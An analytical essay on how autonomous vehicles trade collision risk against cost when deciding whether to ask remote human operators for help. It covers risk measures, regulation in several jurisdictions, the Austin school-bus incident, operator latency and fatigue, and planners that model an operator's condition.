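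The paper's formula can also give later violations less weight than earlier ones. If the planner takes ten steps a second and reduces the weight by 1 per cent at each step, a collision ten seconds ahead uses only 37 per cent as much of the budget as an immediate one. This may help the calculation, but a later collision is no less harmful to the person in the other car.

Because the budget limits an average, the best policy may choose between levels at random. At the truck, let $x$ be the share of passes the vehicle makes unsupervised, with the rest verified. In units of 1 in 100,000, a budget of 1 requires

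$$4x + 0.4(1-x) \le 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x \le \frac{1}{6}.$$

The vehicle can therefore pass alone one time in six, which lowers its average cost from 2.20 to about 2.17 dollars. Each of those passes carries a risk of 4 in 100,000, four times what the limit per manoeuvre allowed.

A common way to solve such a problem is to add a penalty for each expected collision and adjust it until the policy just meets the budget. Here the penalty is about 5,600 dollars, which brings the original 50,000 to 55,600 again. At exactly that price, the two levels cost the same, so the rate of unsupervised passing, one time in six, has to be calculated from the budget.

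A budget for a whole trip has a similar effect without random choices. Suppose a vehicle meets six parked trucks and has a budget of 6 in 100,000 for the trip. It can pass one truck alone and ask for approval at the other five, because $4 + 5 \times 0.4 = 6$. It will pass alone where the wait for an operator is longest, because that saves the most time, but the extra risk falls on whoever is driving towards that truck.

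### Limits on rare and severe losses

An expected total can also hide how losses are distributed. A chance constraint instead limits the probability of exceeding the budget. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) writes it in this form, with discounted costs:

$$P(\text{total safety cost} \le d) \ge 1-\delta.$$

If $d$ is 100,000 dollars of harm and $\delta$ is 1 in a million, at most one trip in a million may cause more harm than that.

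Such a constraint applies to the whole trip, so the right action at the third truck may depend on what happened at the first two. The paper therefore lets the policy use information about the trip so far as well as the current state. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) handles a similar constraint by adding a running record to the state. This turns the problem back into a constrained Markov decision process, which a planner can solve by dynamic programming, working backwards one step at a time.

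A chance constraint ignores how far a loss exceeds the budget. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, measures the average loss in the worst cases. For a loss $X$ and the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}(X) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-t,0)\big] \right\}.$$

The value of $t$ that solves this is the threshold where the worst cases begin, and the rest of the formula adds the average amount by which those cases exceed it.

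The table applies these measures to the two risks from the object-in-the-lane example that have the same expected loss.

| Measure | 2% chance of losing $2,000 | 1 in 50,000 chance of losing $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $40 | $40 |
| Chance of losing more than $1,000 | 2% | 0.002% |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of cases | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Average loss in the worst 1 in 50,000 cases | $2,000 | $2 million |

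A rule that allows at most a 1 per cent chance of losing more than 1,000 dollars rejects the small loss and accepts the large one. A limit of 3,000 dollars on the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of cases does the opposite.

A tail measure such as CVaR can also miss differences in risk if it covers too small a share of the worst outcomes. Suppose every collision at the truck costs 50,000 dollars. Unsupervised and verified autonomy both cause collisions more often than once in a million passes, so the average loss in the worst one in a million passes is 50,000 dollars for both, although one is ten times as risky as the other. CVaR is more useful when collisions differ in severity, and it works best alongside a limit on how often they happen.

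### Safety strictly first

A strict, or lexicographic, ordering compares safety first and uses cost only to break ties. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) ranks possible trajectories in a related way. It gives each traffic rule a priority and compares trajectories by the highest-priority rule each one breaks. The trajectory whose rule has the lower priority is better, and if the priorities are equal, the smaller violation is better. At the truck, a path that crosses the centre line would rank above one that scrapes a pedestrian, however much time the crossing takes.

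*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a looser structure. One rule can outrank another, as avoiding a collision outranks using turn signals correctly. Two rules can also share a rank or have no ranking between them, as in the paper's example of the safety of property and the safety of animals. A weighted sum gives all rules the same rank, while a lexicographic ordering ranks them from first to last. Leaving some rules unranked avoids false precision, but the vehicle may then face two manoeuvres, neither better than the other, and its designers have to give it another way to choose.

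Strict ordering leads to extreme choices when safety is a probability, because options rarely tie exactly on safety. Suppose a specialist driver could lower the risk at the truck from 0.40 to 0.39 in 100,000 for 400 dollars. Strict ordering would require hiring the specialist, at 398 dollars more than verification, for a reduction of 1 in 10 million. That is about 4 billion dollars for each collision avoided. If waiting behind the truck is safer still, the vehicle will wait for as long as the truck is there.

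A tolerance solves this by treating all risks below, say, 1 in 100,000 as equally safe. The vehicle then uses the cheapest of those options, as it would under a limit. Zilberstein's ordering avoids the problem differently. Many plans can satisfy his condition that the goal stays within reach, and cost can decide between them.

One advantage of a strict ordering over a limit is that it always produces an answer. Suppose no operator is available and the vehicle has stopped behind the truck just after a blind bend. If waiting there carries a risk of 2 in 100,000 and passing alone carries a risk of 4, both options exceed the limit of 1. A planner with only a limit would have no permitted action, but one with a strict ordering would wait, since that is less dangerous. Brettin and colleagues allow for this case. They follow an earlier definition of a "safe state" as one that poses no unreasonable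 risk, and note that a minimal risk condition may not meet it. A planner that uses a limit therefore also needs a rule for when every option exceeds it.

### Is the cheapest choice safe if the costs are right?

A supporter of pricing could argue that none of these limits is necessary. If the costs are right, the cheapest choice already includes all the safety worth paying for, and a limit can only make the result worse. The argument depends on four premises:

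1. All harms and savings share one scale.
2. The planner knows the probabilities.
3. The costs include everyone exposed to the risk.
4. The average is the right summary of uncertain outcomes.

The most disputed part is the common scale for deaths and delays. If a statistical life is worth 14.2 million dollars, the official US value, and a minute is worth 1 dollar, then one death counts as much as 14.2 million one-minute delays. A critic can object that no number of such delays adds up to a death, since each delayed person loses only a minute. EU law gives this view some support, as Annex II of Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires an automated driving system to "give the highest priority to the protection of human life".

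However, an operator who refuses to put a price on risk still trades money for safety. The limit at the truck implied a collision price of about 55,600 dollars, and the specialist driver implied one of 4 billion dollars. The extra 398 dollars for the specialist could instead pay for 199 ordinary approvals, which would prevent about 72,000 times as many collisions. An operator who never calculates these implied prices may spend a lot on measures that do little to reduce risk.

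Too much caution can also cause deaths, for example if it makes robotaxis so slow or expensive that passengers go back to driving themselves. Suppose a fleet causes half as many deaths per mile as human drivers, whose rate is 1.11 per 100 million miles, and passes a parked truck once every 1,000 miles. If 2.6 per cent of collisions at the truck kill one person, verification prevents about 0.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That benefit disappears if the limit shifts more than about 14 per cent of the fleet's mileage to human drivers. A charge of 2 dollars per 1,000 miles is unlikely to shift that much, but a limit that kept most of the fleet off the road could.

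These replies show that limits have costs and that somebody should calculate them, but not that every trade with a net benefit is fair. An oncoming driver can accept that safety budgets are finite and still object to facing four times the normal risk so that somebody else can save 20 cents.

The premise about probabilities fails in a predictable direction, because a planner that minimizes cost tends to select options whose risk it has underestimated. Suppose the true risk of passing is 5 in 100,000 at every truck, and the vehicle's estimate is equally likely to be 2.5 or 7.5. The estimates are right on average, but the vehicle passes alone only when its estimate is below the break-even value of 4.4. Its estimate is therefore 2.5 whenever it passes alone, and the true risk is twice that.

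Better statistics can correct this. A vehicle that knew how noisy its estimates were would adjust both to 5 and always ask for approval. A numerical limit would not remove the problem, because the vehicle would compare the same faulty estimates with the limit. But engineers can also base a limit on something they can check directly. For example, they could forbid unsupervised passing whenever the vehicle sees less than 100 metres of the oncoming lane. Even a rule like this requires some knowledge of the risk. In *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues assume that the system's model of its own actions is sufficiently correct wherever the profile lets it act autonomously.

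Counting everyone exposed would close the gap between a company's losses and society's, but a total still doesn't show who bears the risk. Suppose a delivery driver is exposed to 500 unsupervised passes a year on the same street, each with a 4 in 100,000 risk of a collision with that driver. The driver's chance of at least one collision in a year is about 2 per cent. The expected cost would be the same if the passes exposed 500 different drivers once each.

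The usual answer is that risks even out, because the people robotaxis endanger also ride in them or use streets that they make safer. This is plausible in a city where most people use the service, but much less so for someone who lives beside a depot and never takes a robotaxi. A limit on each person's yearly risk would protect that person, but the fleet operator would have to know how often its vehicles meet the same people. A limit on the risk of each manoeuvre is easier to apply but protects people less, because it does not restrict the number of manoeuvres.

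Averages work well when collisions are independent and the fleet is large. At a collision rate of 4 in 100,000, a million unsupervised passes a year cause an average of 40 collisions, and in most years the number will be between about 28 and 52. But vehicles that share software can fail together. Suppose a software update has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault that causes 500 collisions before engineers withdraw it. The expected number of collisions is 5, the same as for an update that always causes 5.

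An expected-cost calculation can include the extra harm from a cluster of collisions, such as crowded hospitals and a suspended service, if somebody has foreseen the cluster and can estimate that harm. CVaR depends less on such an estimate, because it distinguishes the two updates once the number of collisions is in the model. In the worst 1 per cent of cases, one update causes 500 collisions and the other 5. Neither method helps if the model treats failures as independent when they are not.

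### How the law sets the limit

British workplace safety law uses a price and a limit together. Employers have to reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal interpreted this as a comparison between the risk and the sacrifice needed to avoid it, in which an employer may omit a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. In the notation of the truck example, the vehicle may go without help only if

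$$h > k\,(p-r)\,D,$$

where $k$ is well above 1. The least-cost rule is the same formula with $k = 1$.

At the truck, verification costs 2 dollars and prevents an expected loss of 1.80 dollars. The cost is larger than the benefit, but not grossly larger, so under this test the vehicle should ask. If $k$ were 3, a value chosen only for illustration, the vehicle could pass without asking when $p$ is below about 1.5 in 100,000, compared with 4.4 in 100,000 under the least-cost rule.

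The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, suggests in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that the highest tolerable risk of death for a member of the public from an activity imposed on them is 1 in 10,000 a year. If 2.6 per cent of the collisions in the delivery driver's case killed the driver, unsupervised passing would give the driver a yearly risk of death of about 5 in 10,000, which exceeds that limit. With verification, the risk would be about 0.5 in 10,000.

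Standards for automated driving usually compare the vehicle with human drivers instead. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving (2017) wanted the authorities to license such systems only if they were expected to cause less harm than human driving, which it called a positive balance of risks. Since one type of manoeuvre barely changes a fleet's crash rate, a fleet can meet this test and still take four times a human driver's risk at every parked truck.

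The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard. The government must write safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", which excludes the drunk, tired and distracted drivers who raise the average risk. The principles must also aim to improve road safety overall. If the human driver at the truck is careful and competent, applying the standard to each manoeuvre would give the limit in this section, 1 in 100,000. Applying it to all driving together would allow some manoeuvres to be riskier than that.

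In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 requires a fully automated vehicle to be free of unreasonable safety risks compared with similar transport services. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, using accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art, where available. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, provides technical guidance on setting them.

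A footnote to the regulation gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 15 miles an hour and one parked truck every 1,000 miles, passing trucks unsupervised would use about 16 per cent of that allowance. A manufacturer could offset this with safer driving elsewhere, so the figure would not determine whether the vehicle should pass unsupervised.

Other parts of the regulation do not allow such compensation. If a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system may not weight people by their personal characteristics. It also may not put the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of its occupants. A manufacturer could not comply by giving pedestrians a lower weight in the planner and compensating with more comfort or speed.

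Since 2022, EU law has also limited registrations of driverless vehicles to 1,500 a year for each vehicle type, which restricts the total harm from a fault shared by all vehicles of one type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts this limit first for automated valet parking systems. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for their tests. The systems may drive at no more than 30 kilometres an hour and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in their path. Such an absolute rule is easier to meet at parking speed, where stopping takes little time and seldom puts anyone in danger.

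The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted a global framework for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also have an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles on the road. UN News (2026) reports that the vehicles must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

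The framework consists of two instruments, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185. Regulation 185 was not yet in force in October 2026. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the countries in the underlying agreement have six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. Some countries also have to pass their own rules first. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, says Canada is one of them. It also says that a system may not rely on software that modifies itself by learning in real time. This rule could restrict how a competence-aware system widens its own autonomy profile.

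### Rules on remote staff and response times

A limit that forbids the vehicle from acting alone works only if someone responds or the vehicle can stop safely. EU Regulation 2022/1426 deals mainly with the equipment for this. If remote operators are part of the safety concept, passengers must be able to call one through an audiovisual link. Cameras must show the operator the vehicle's interior and surroundings, and the operator must be able to open a powered door. The vehicle must record each request it sends and each instruction it receives. These provisions set no ratio of vehicles to operators and no maximum response time, although the manufacturer's operating manual must specify whether the vehicle needs a remote operator.

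According to DGITM (2024), French law requires a remote operator to have an authorisation and a driving licence for the vehicle's category. A decree of August 2022 also distinguishes the operators who intervene from a supervisor who checks that they follow the procedures.

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, comes close to prescribing verified autonomy for some manoeuvres. If a driverless vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must enter a minimal risk condition and propose manoeuvres to a human technical supervisor, who decides whether to approve one. A vehicle that had to cross a solid line to pass the truck would need that approval regardless of its risk estimate or the length of the queue.

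Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, whose duties on companies began in July 2026, an emergency official can send a company an electronic message marking an area for its vehicles to leave or avoid. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet accordingly. This rule addresses blocked ambulances and fire engines. It does not limit how long an operator can take to answer a vehicle waiting behind a truck, so the company still chooses how many operators to employ.

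## When the person who helps can be wrong or late

A person can answer promptly and still be wrong. The first competence-aware model made little allowance for this. According to *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023), it assumed a single operator who behaves consistently, never drives unsafely and can always rescue the vehicle, though at a high cost. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) had already criticised the model for treating the human driver as perfect, which means a planner can always restore safety by handing over control.

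The function $\tau$, which gives the results of human driving, can include a chance of a crash, which the truck example put at 1 in 100,000. But that chance stays the same whether the operator has just arrived or is in the eleventh hour of a shift. A planner that sets the chance to zero will treat manual control as a safe way out of any situation.

### What a fallible helper is worth

In the truck example, passing alone had an expected collision cost of 5 dollars, and approval cost 2 dollars. If $c$ is the share of collisions that the operator prevents, verified autonomy costs

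$$2 + (1-c) \times 5 \text{ dollars.}$$

| Share of collisions prevented | Cost of verified autonomy (dollars) | Residual risk, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.50 | 1 |
| 80% | 3.00 | 2 |
| 60% | 4.00 | 4 |
| 40% | 5.00 | 6 |
| 20% | 6.00 | 8 |

At 40 per cent, asking costs as much as passing alone. Asking is still safer, since passing alone has a risk of 10 in 100,000, but a least-cost planner would no longer favour asking. To meet a limit of 1 in 100,000, the operator has to do much better and prevent at least 90 per cent of collisions.

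The break-even value also depends on the cost of a collision. At the social cost of 500,000 dollars, passing alone costs 50 dollars, so asking is worthwhile if the operator prevents more than 4 per cent of collisions.

The formula leaves out collisions that an operator causes by sending forward a vehicle that would otherwise have stayed still. If one answer in 20,000 causes such a collision, each request costs 2.50 dollars more on average. Asking an operator who prevents 90 per cent of the vehicle's own collisions then also costs 5 dollars, which is again no better than passing alone.

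### The school bus in Austin

A person's answer had this kind of effect in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, though nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary record of the case (HWY26FH007) in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped. The road had two through-lanes in each direction, an eastbound turn lane and no central divider. The road was dry and the morning was clear.

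A Waymo vehicle with nobody inside was coming the other way and was the first to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo vehicle sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

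The software's first decision was right, and the human check reversed it. The agent was only answering a question of fact, but the "No" had the effect of approving the manoeuvre. Manual control would not have guaranteed a stop either, since the other five vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger cars with human drivers.

A planner can allow for wrong answers by treating a reply as evidence. Suppose the software is 95 per cent sure that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2 per cent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

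$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.02}{0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 28\%.$$

That is far too high to justify driving past children. A "No" from a second agent would reduce it to about 0.8 per cent, but only if the two agents erred independently. If both misread the same dim or badly framed picture, the second answer adds little.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave that answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. An ordinary delay of a fraction of a second seems unlikely to explain the error, because four cars passed between the vehicle's stop and the agent's reply, and the stop arms were still out afterwards. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

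There were other such incidents. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. The NTSB is also investigating a pass on 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that it is investigating one on 25 March. The published facts about these other cases do not show whether a remote agent contributed, so they are better evidence about the software than about remote agents.

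### Whether a vehicle can reject bad advice

All seven companies assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox wrote in its letter that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". May Mobility's software must validate each suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. Five weeks after the incident in Austin, Waymo wrote that its driving system is designed to refuse unsafe paths.

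The examples in the letters concern things the vehicle can detect for itself. Motional's vehicle will not proceed if there is an object in the planned path. In a video Waymo cites, its vehicle delays a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. At the school bus, the way ahead was clear, but the state of the signals made it illegal to proceed. The vehicle had sent a query about those signals, and software that is uncertain of a fact has little basis for overruling the person who supplies it.

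The companies' assurances may therefore hold for suggested paths but not for factual answers. A vehicle could guard against a wrong answer with a fixed rule, such as staying stopped whenever its cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the agent answers. This rule would delay the vehicle whenever the cameras were mistaken.

One incident shows that a helper can make things worse, but it gives no value for $c$. The senator also asked for every crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional reported none. Waymo and May Mobility declined to answer in a public letter, citing confidentiality.

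### How late the help arrives

A correct answer can also come too late. Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the operator. The vehicle waits longer than this for an answer, because the operator also has to look at the scene, decide and enter a reply. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected these one-way latencies:

| Company | Typical latency (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
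|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 | – |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional, vehicle to operator | 300 | – |
| Motional, operator to vehicle | 80 | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and adds that no study or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

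The difference matters when judging Waymo's overseas staff. At 25 miles an hour, a car travels about 1.1 metres in an extra 100 milliseconds. If the agent takes five seconds to answer, an oncoming car at that speed travels 56 metres. For remote assistance, the agent's reading and thinking time matters much more than the distance to Manila. The street may have changed by the time an approval arrives, so the vehicle has to check the oncoming lane again before it pulls out.

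In remote driving, delay affects every steering correction. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared steering commands with the vehicle's response over about 250 seconds of driving. The combined delay from the network and steering system could reach 750 milliseconds, and the researchers considered their system safe only below 20 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the car travels 4.2 metres before it responds. They attribute the steering system's part of the delay largely to the vehicle's own controls, so a faster network would remove only some of the total.

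Average latency can hide the periods of greatest risk. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier findings that remote drivers cope better with a small, steady delay than with one that varies widely. A driver can learn to steer slightly early if the delay is always the same. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) tested a camera-based steering program instead of a human driver and found that its lane keeping did not worsen in proportion to the delay. Planning around a typical delay of 120 milliseconds may therefore badly underestimate the risk when the delay reaches 500 milliseconds.

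Remote drivers make mistakes on real streets too. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyses 183 occasions in Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car had to intervene because of the remote driver's performance. With experience, the remote drivers braked, accelerated and steered less harshly. Calculating an error rate would also require the distance driven, but the interventions show why these tests included a safety driver.

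### How quickly a supervisor can take over

Supervised autonomy leaves the person much less time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, finds no agreed figure for how long drivers need to take over from an automated car. It cites an analysis of 520 cases from the research literature in which the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, the means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The driver's age, the traffic, the urgency and whatever else the driver was doing all affect takeover time.

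Suppose the vehicle is passing the parked truck at 10 miles an hour when an oncoming car appears 60 metres away at 30 miles an hour. The gap closes by about 49 metres in 2.72 seconds, which leaves the supervisor 11 metres, or 0.6 seconds, to brake or steer away.

Warnings often come later than drivers need. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars in situations beyond the limits of their lane-keeping systems. One car warned the driver to take over an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. The paper gives 2.72 seconds as the minimum a driver generally needs, but this is an average, so many drivers need longer.

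These times are measured from a warning, so they are optimistic for the truck. If the truck fails to detect an oncoming car, it won't warn the supervisor, who has to notice the danger without help.

### Attention during a long watch

People find it hard to keep watching a machine that rarely fails. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who passively supervise an automated system become worse at predicting what it will do and at processing new information. When the system fails, they may struggle to understand why and choose the right response.

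*Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions* measured this decline in 48 drivers. After 40 minutes of monotonous automated driving, they were slower and less accurate in a signal detection task. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) cites earlier work that found signs of fatigue, such as sleepiness and a wandering mind, after as little as 15 minutes.

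Some researchers doubt that such results apply well to real work. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports Hancock's argument that laboratories create the decline by imposing an artificial watch on people. It counters that drivers of automated cars also become worse at detecting critical events in realistic, safety-critical settings. This is a good reply for supervised autonomy, but it applies less to remote assistants, who answer short requests and have no single vehicle to watch. May Mobility's break after every 75 minutes of work would come too late for the drivers in the 40-minute study, though it may suit people whose task keeps changing.

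For a planner, this means that $c$ can fall during a shift. Supervision at the truck also cost 2 dollars and stopped 80 per cent of collisions. If a long watch halves that share, the total expected cost with supervision, including the remaining collisions, is 5 dollars, which is no better than passing alone. A planner with a fixed model of the supervisor would still estimate it at 3 dollars.

Better driving software lowers the collision probability $p$, but it may also make the supervisor less likely to catch the collisions that remain. A supervisor who has watched 10,000 uneventful passes has good reason to expect another. In *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025) call for research on how to keep operators aware of the situation over time, especially as they gain confidence in the vehicle.

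### What the remote person can see

A remote operator's judgement also depends on the camera view. Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026), in *A matter of perspective?*, say that views from a camera at driver's height often hide objects or distort distances. They had 37 people make decisions at busy intersections in clear weather and fog, using three camera perspectives, and tested the effect of adding sensor data to the video. Schrank, in *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness*, reports that the perspective affected measures such as decision time, and that the added data helped compensate for poor visibility. The best perspective depended on the situation.

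No display can show what the sensors have not detected, so a remote operator cannot prevent a collision with a car still hidden behind the parked truck. This is a reason for the vehicle to edge out before it requests help.

Operators can also intervene too often. In *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, Bogg and Birrell gave people who monitored automated vehicles a timer showing how long a vehicle had stood still, and an alert ten seconds after it stopped. They removed the alert on some occasions to measure its effect, and found that it reduced unnecessary interventions. A small change to the screen can therefore change the probability of an override, which a planner would otherwise treat as depending only on the person.

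### The risk of waiting in traffic

While the vehicle waits for an answer, another driver may run into it. Let $w$ be the chance of such a collision per minute and $t$ the wait in minutes. The total risk of asking is then $r + wt$, and asking is more dangerous than passing alone when

$$t > \frac{p-r}{w}.$$

Suppose $w$ is 1 in 100,000 on a straight street and 5 in 100,000 just after a blind bend. With the truck's original risks of 10 in 100,000 for passing alone and 1 in 100,000 with approval, asking remains safer for up to nine minutes on the straight street, but for less than two after the bend.

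The least-cost planner stops waiting for help sooner. After the bend, each minute of waiting adds 2.50 dollars in collision cost and 1 dollar in delay. Asking starts out 2.50 dollars cheaper than passing alone, but this advantage disappears after about 43 seconds. For the next minute or so, passing alone is cheaper but still more dangerous than waiting. The queues described earlier can easily last that long.

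Waiting also uses up the safety margin. In the example where approval left a margin of 0.6 in 100,000, a seven-second wait after the blind bend would use all of it.

Several companies say their vehicles pull off the road when nobody answers. This avoids most of this risk, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that it assumes the vehicle can reach the roadside without the guidance it was asking for. According to the NTSB, a Waymo vehicle stopped in the traffic lane after striking a student in Santa Monica, who reported minor injuries. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the vehicle to the kerb. Stopping at once after a collision is sensible, but this case shows that a vehicle may also depend on a person to get out of the lane.

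Waymo has a tool for vehicles that have stopped in a dangerous place, the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the vehicle to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour. In February 2026, the company wrote that nobody had yet used the tool outside training. If Motional's staff cannot resolve a problem remotely, the vehicle stays where it stopped, and Motional may send someone to it.

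### Operators whose condition is hidden

Costen and colleagues replaced the perfect human with one whose performance changes. At every step, their planner chooses whether a person or the software controls the machine. It cannot observe the person's condition directly, so it keeps a probability for each possible condition and updates these probabilities after each step's result. They model this as a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a planning problem in which only part of the state is visible.

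In the main example, a drone has to take a good photograph at each of four places. An alert person succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a tired one 30 per cent and the software 60 per cent. Another attempt at the same place uses 20 units of fuel, and a flight to a different place uses 60. The person starts alert, becomes tired at an unpredictable moment and does not recover.

Suppose the planner is 80 per cent sure that the person is alert, and the person then takes a bad photograph. The probability that the person is alert falls to

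$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 36\%.$$

The person's expected success rate on the next attempt drops from 78 to about 52 per cent. This is below the software's 60 per cent, so the software should take the next photograph.

Over 2,000 simulated missions, this planner used less fuel than either a planner that assumed people tire after a fixed number of tasks or one that estimated their condition without using results. The savings were only a few per cent when all the planners used the correct average for how fast people tire. They were much larger when people tired sooner than the planners assumed, because the planner with the fixed number kept giving control to a tired person.

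The second test used the computer game *Angry Birds*, with a strong and a weak program standing in for the human player. The planner was not told which program was playing. It scored better than a planner that treated every player as the average of the two, and its advantage came from games in which the player's skill was uncertain. Neither test involved real people, so the results show what a planner can gain from tracking a person's condition if it has a good model of how that condition affects performance.

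The method is hard to apply to road safety because bad approvals rarely cause collisions. A tired person is seven times as likely as an alert one to take a poor photograph, so a single poor photograph is strong evidence of tiredness. At the truck, suppose the collision risk is 1 in 100,000 with an alert operator and 7 in 100,000 with a tired one. A safe pass is then almost equally likely with either, so it gives the planner almost no evidence of whether the operator is tired. The planner would need signs of trouble that appear sooner, such as slow replies or wrong answers to test questions. Waymo already measures its agents' accuracy and handling time, and withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake until they retrain.

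A follow-up paper, *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues), considers several robots that share one person whose attention or skill they can't directly observe. This is closer to a robotaxi fleet, where each request for help also affects what is available to other vehicles.

### The contextual competence-aware system

Costen and colleagues' planner chooses only who is in control. Mahmud and colleagues keep the four levels of autonomy and add the operator's condition to the competence-aware system. An extended state in their contextual model has three parts:

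$$\bar s = (s_H,\, s,\, l).$$

As before, $s$ is the road situation and $l$ the last level used. The new part, $s_H$, records each operator's condition and circumstances such as the weather and the demand from other vehicles. An operator may be tired, busy or on a poor connection. $s_H$ can affect the probabilities of approval and override, the results of human driving and the cost of help. Another function, $T_H$, gives the probability that $s_H$ changes from one step to the next, so the planner can arrange to need help when the right person is likely to be free.

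Mahmud and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a robot that must cross ice to reach its best destination. An expert operator can guide it across, but an apprentice would probably let it slide into the water. Each is on duty half the time. The original competence-aware system cannot tell them apart, so it treats them as one operator who succeeds on ice about half the time, and it always chooses a worse destination. The contextual system crosses when the expert is on duty and asks for help only on the ice.

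Knowing the operator improves the result here, but at the truck it can save money while increasing the risk. Suppose a fresh operator prevents 90 per cent of collisions and a tired one 30 per cent, each is on duty half the time, and the vehicle can only ask for approval or pass alone. A planner that uses only the average of 60 per cent always asks, at a cost of 4 dollars. A planner that can detect which operator is on duty passes alone when the operator is tired, because asking would then cost 5.50 dollars and passing alone costs 5. This lowers the average cost to 3.75 dollars but raises the average collision risk from 4 to 5.5 in 100,000. If the risk limit were 1 in 100,000, the vehicle would have to wait for the fresh operator.

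Mahmud and colleagues tested their system on a version of the drone task in which one operator serves several drones and can be available, partly available or busy. All the planners in this comparison started with an accurate model of how the operator would respond.

| Planner | Task reward | Human cost | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator only | 262.52 | 240.81 | 21.70 |
| Model of Costen and colleagues, with the operator's condition visible | 285.81 | 178.40 | 107.40 |
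| The same model, counting human cost | 227.80 | 52.35 | 174.90 |
| Original competence-aware system | 260.01 | 143.70 | 116.00 |
| Contextual competence-aware system | 212.58 | 24.35 | 188.23 |

The contextual system had the highest total because it used people much less. Compared with the original system, it cut human cost by 83 per cent, from 143.7 to 24.35, but its task reward also fell by 18 per cent, from 260.0 to 212.6. The person was at least as good as the drone's software at every place, so relying less on the person meant giving up some performance.

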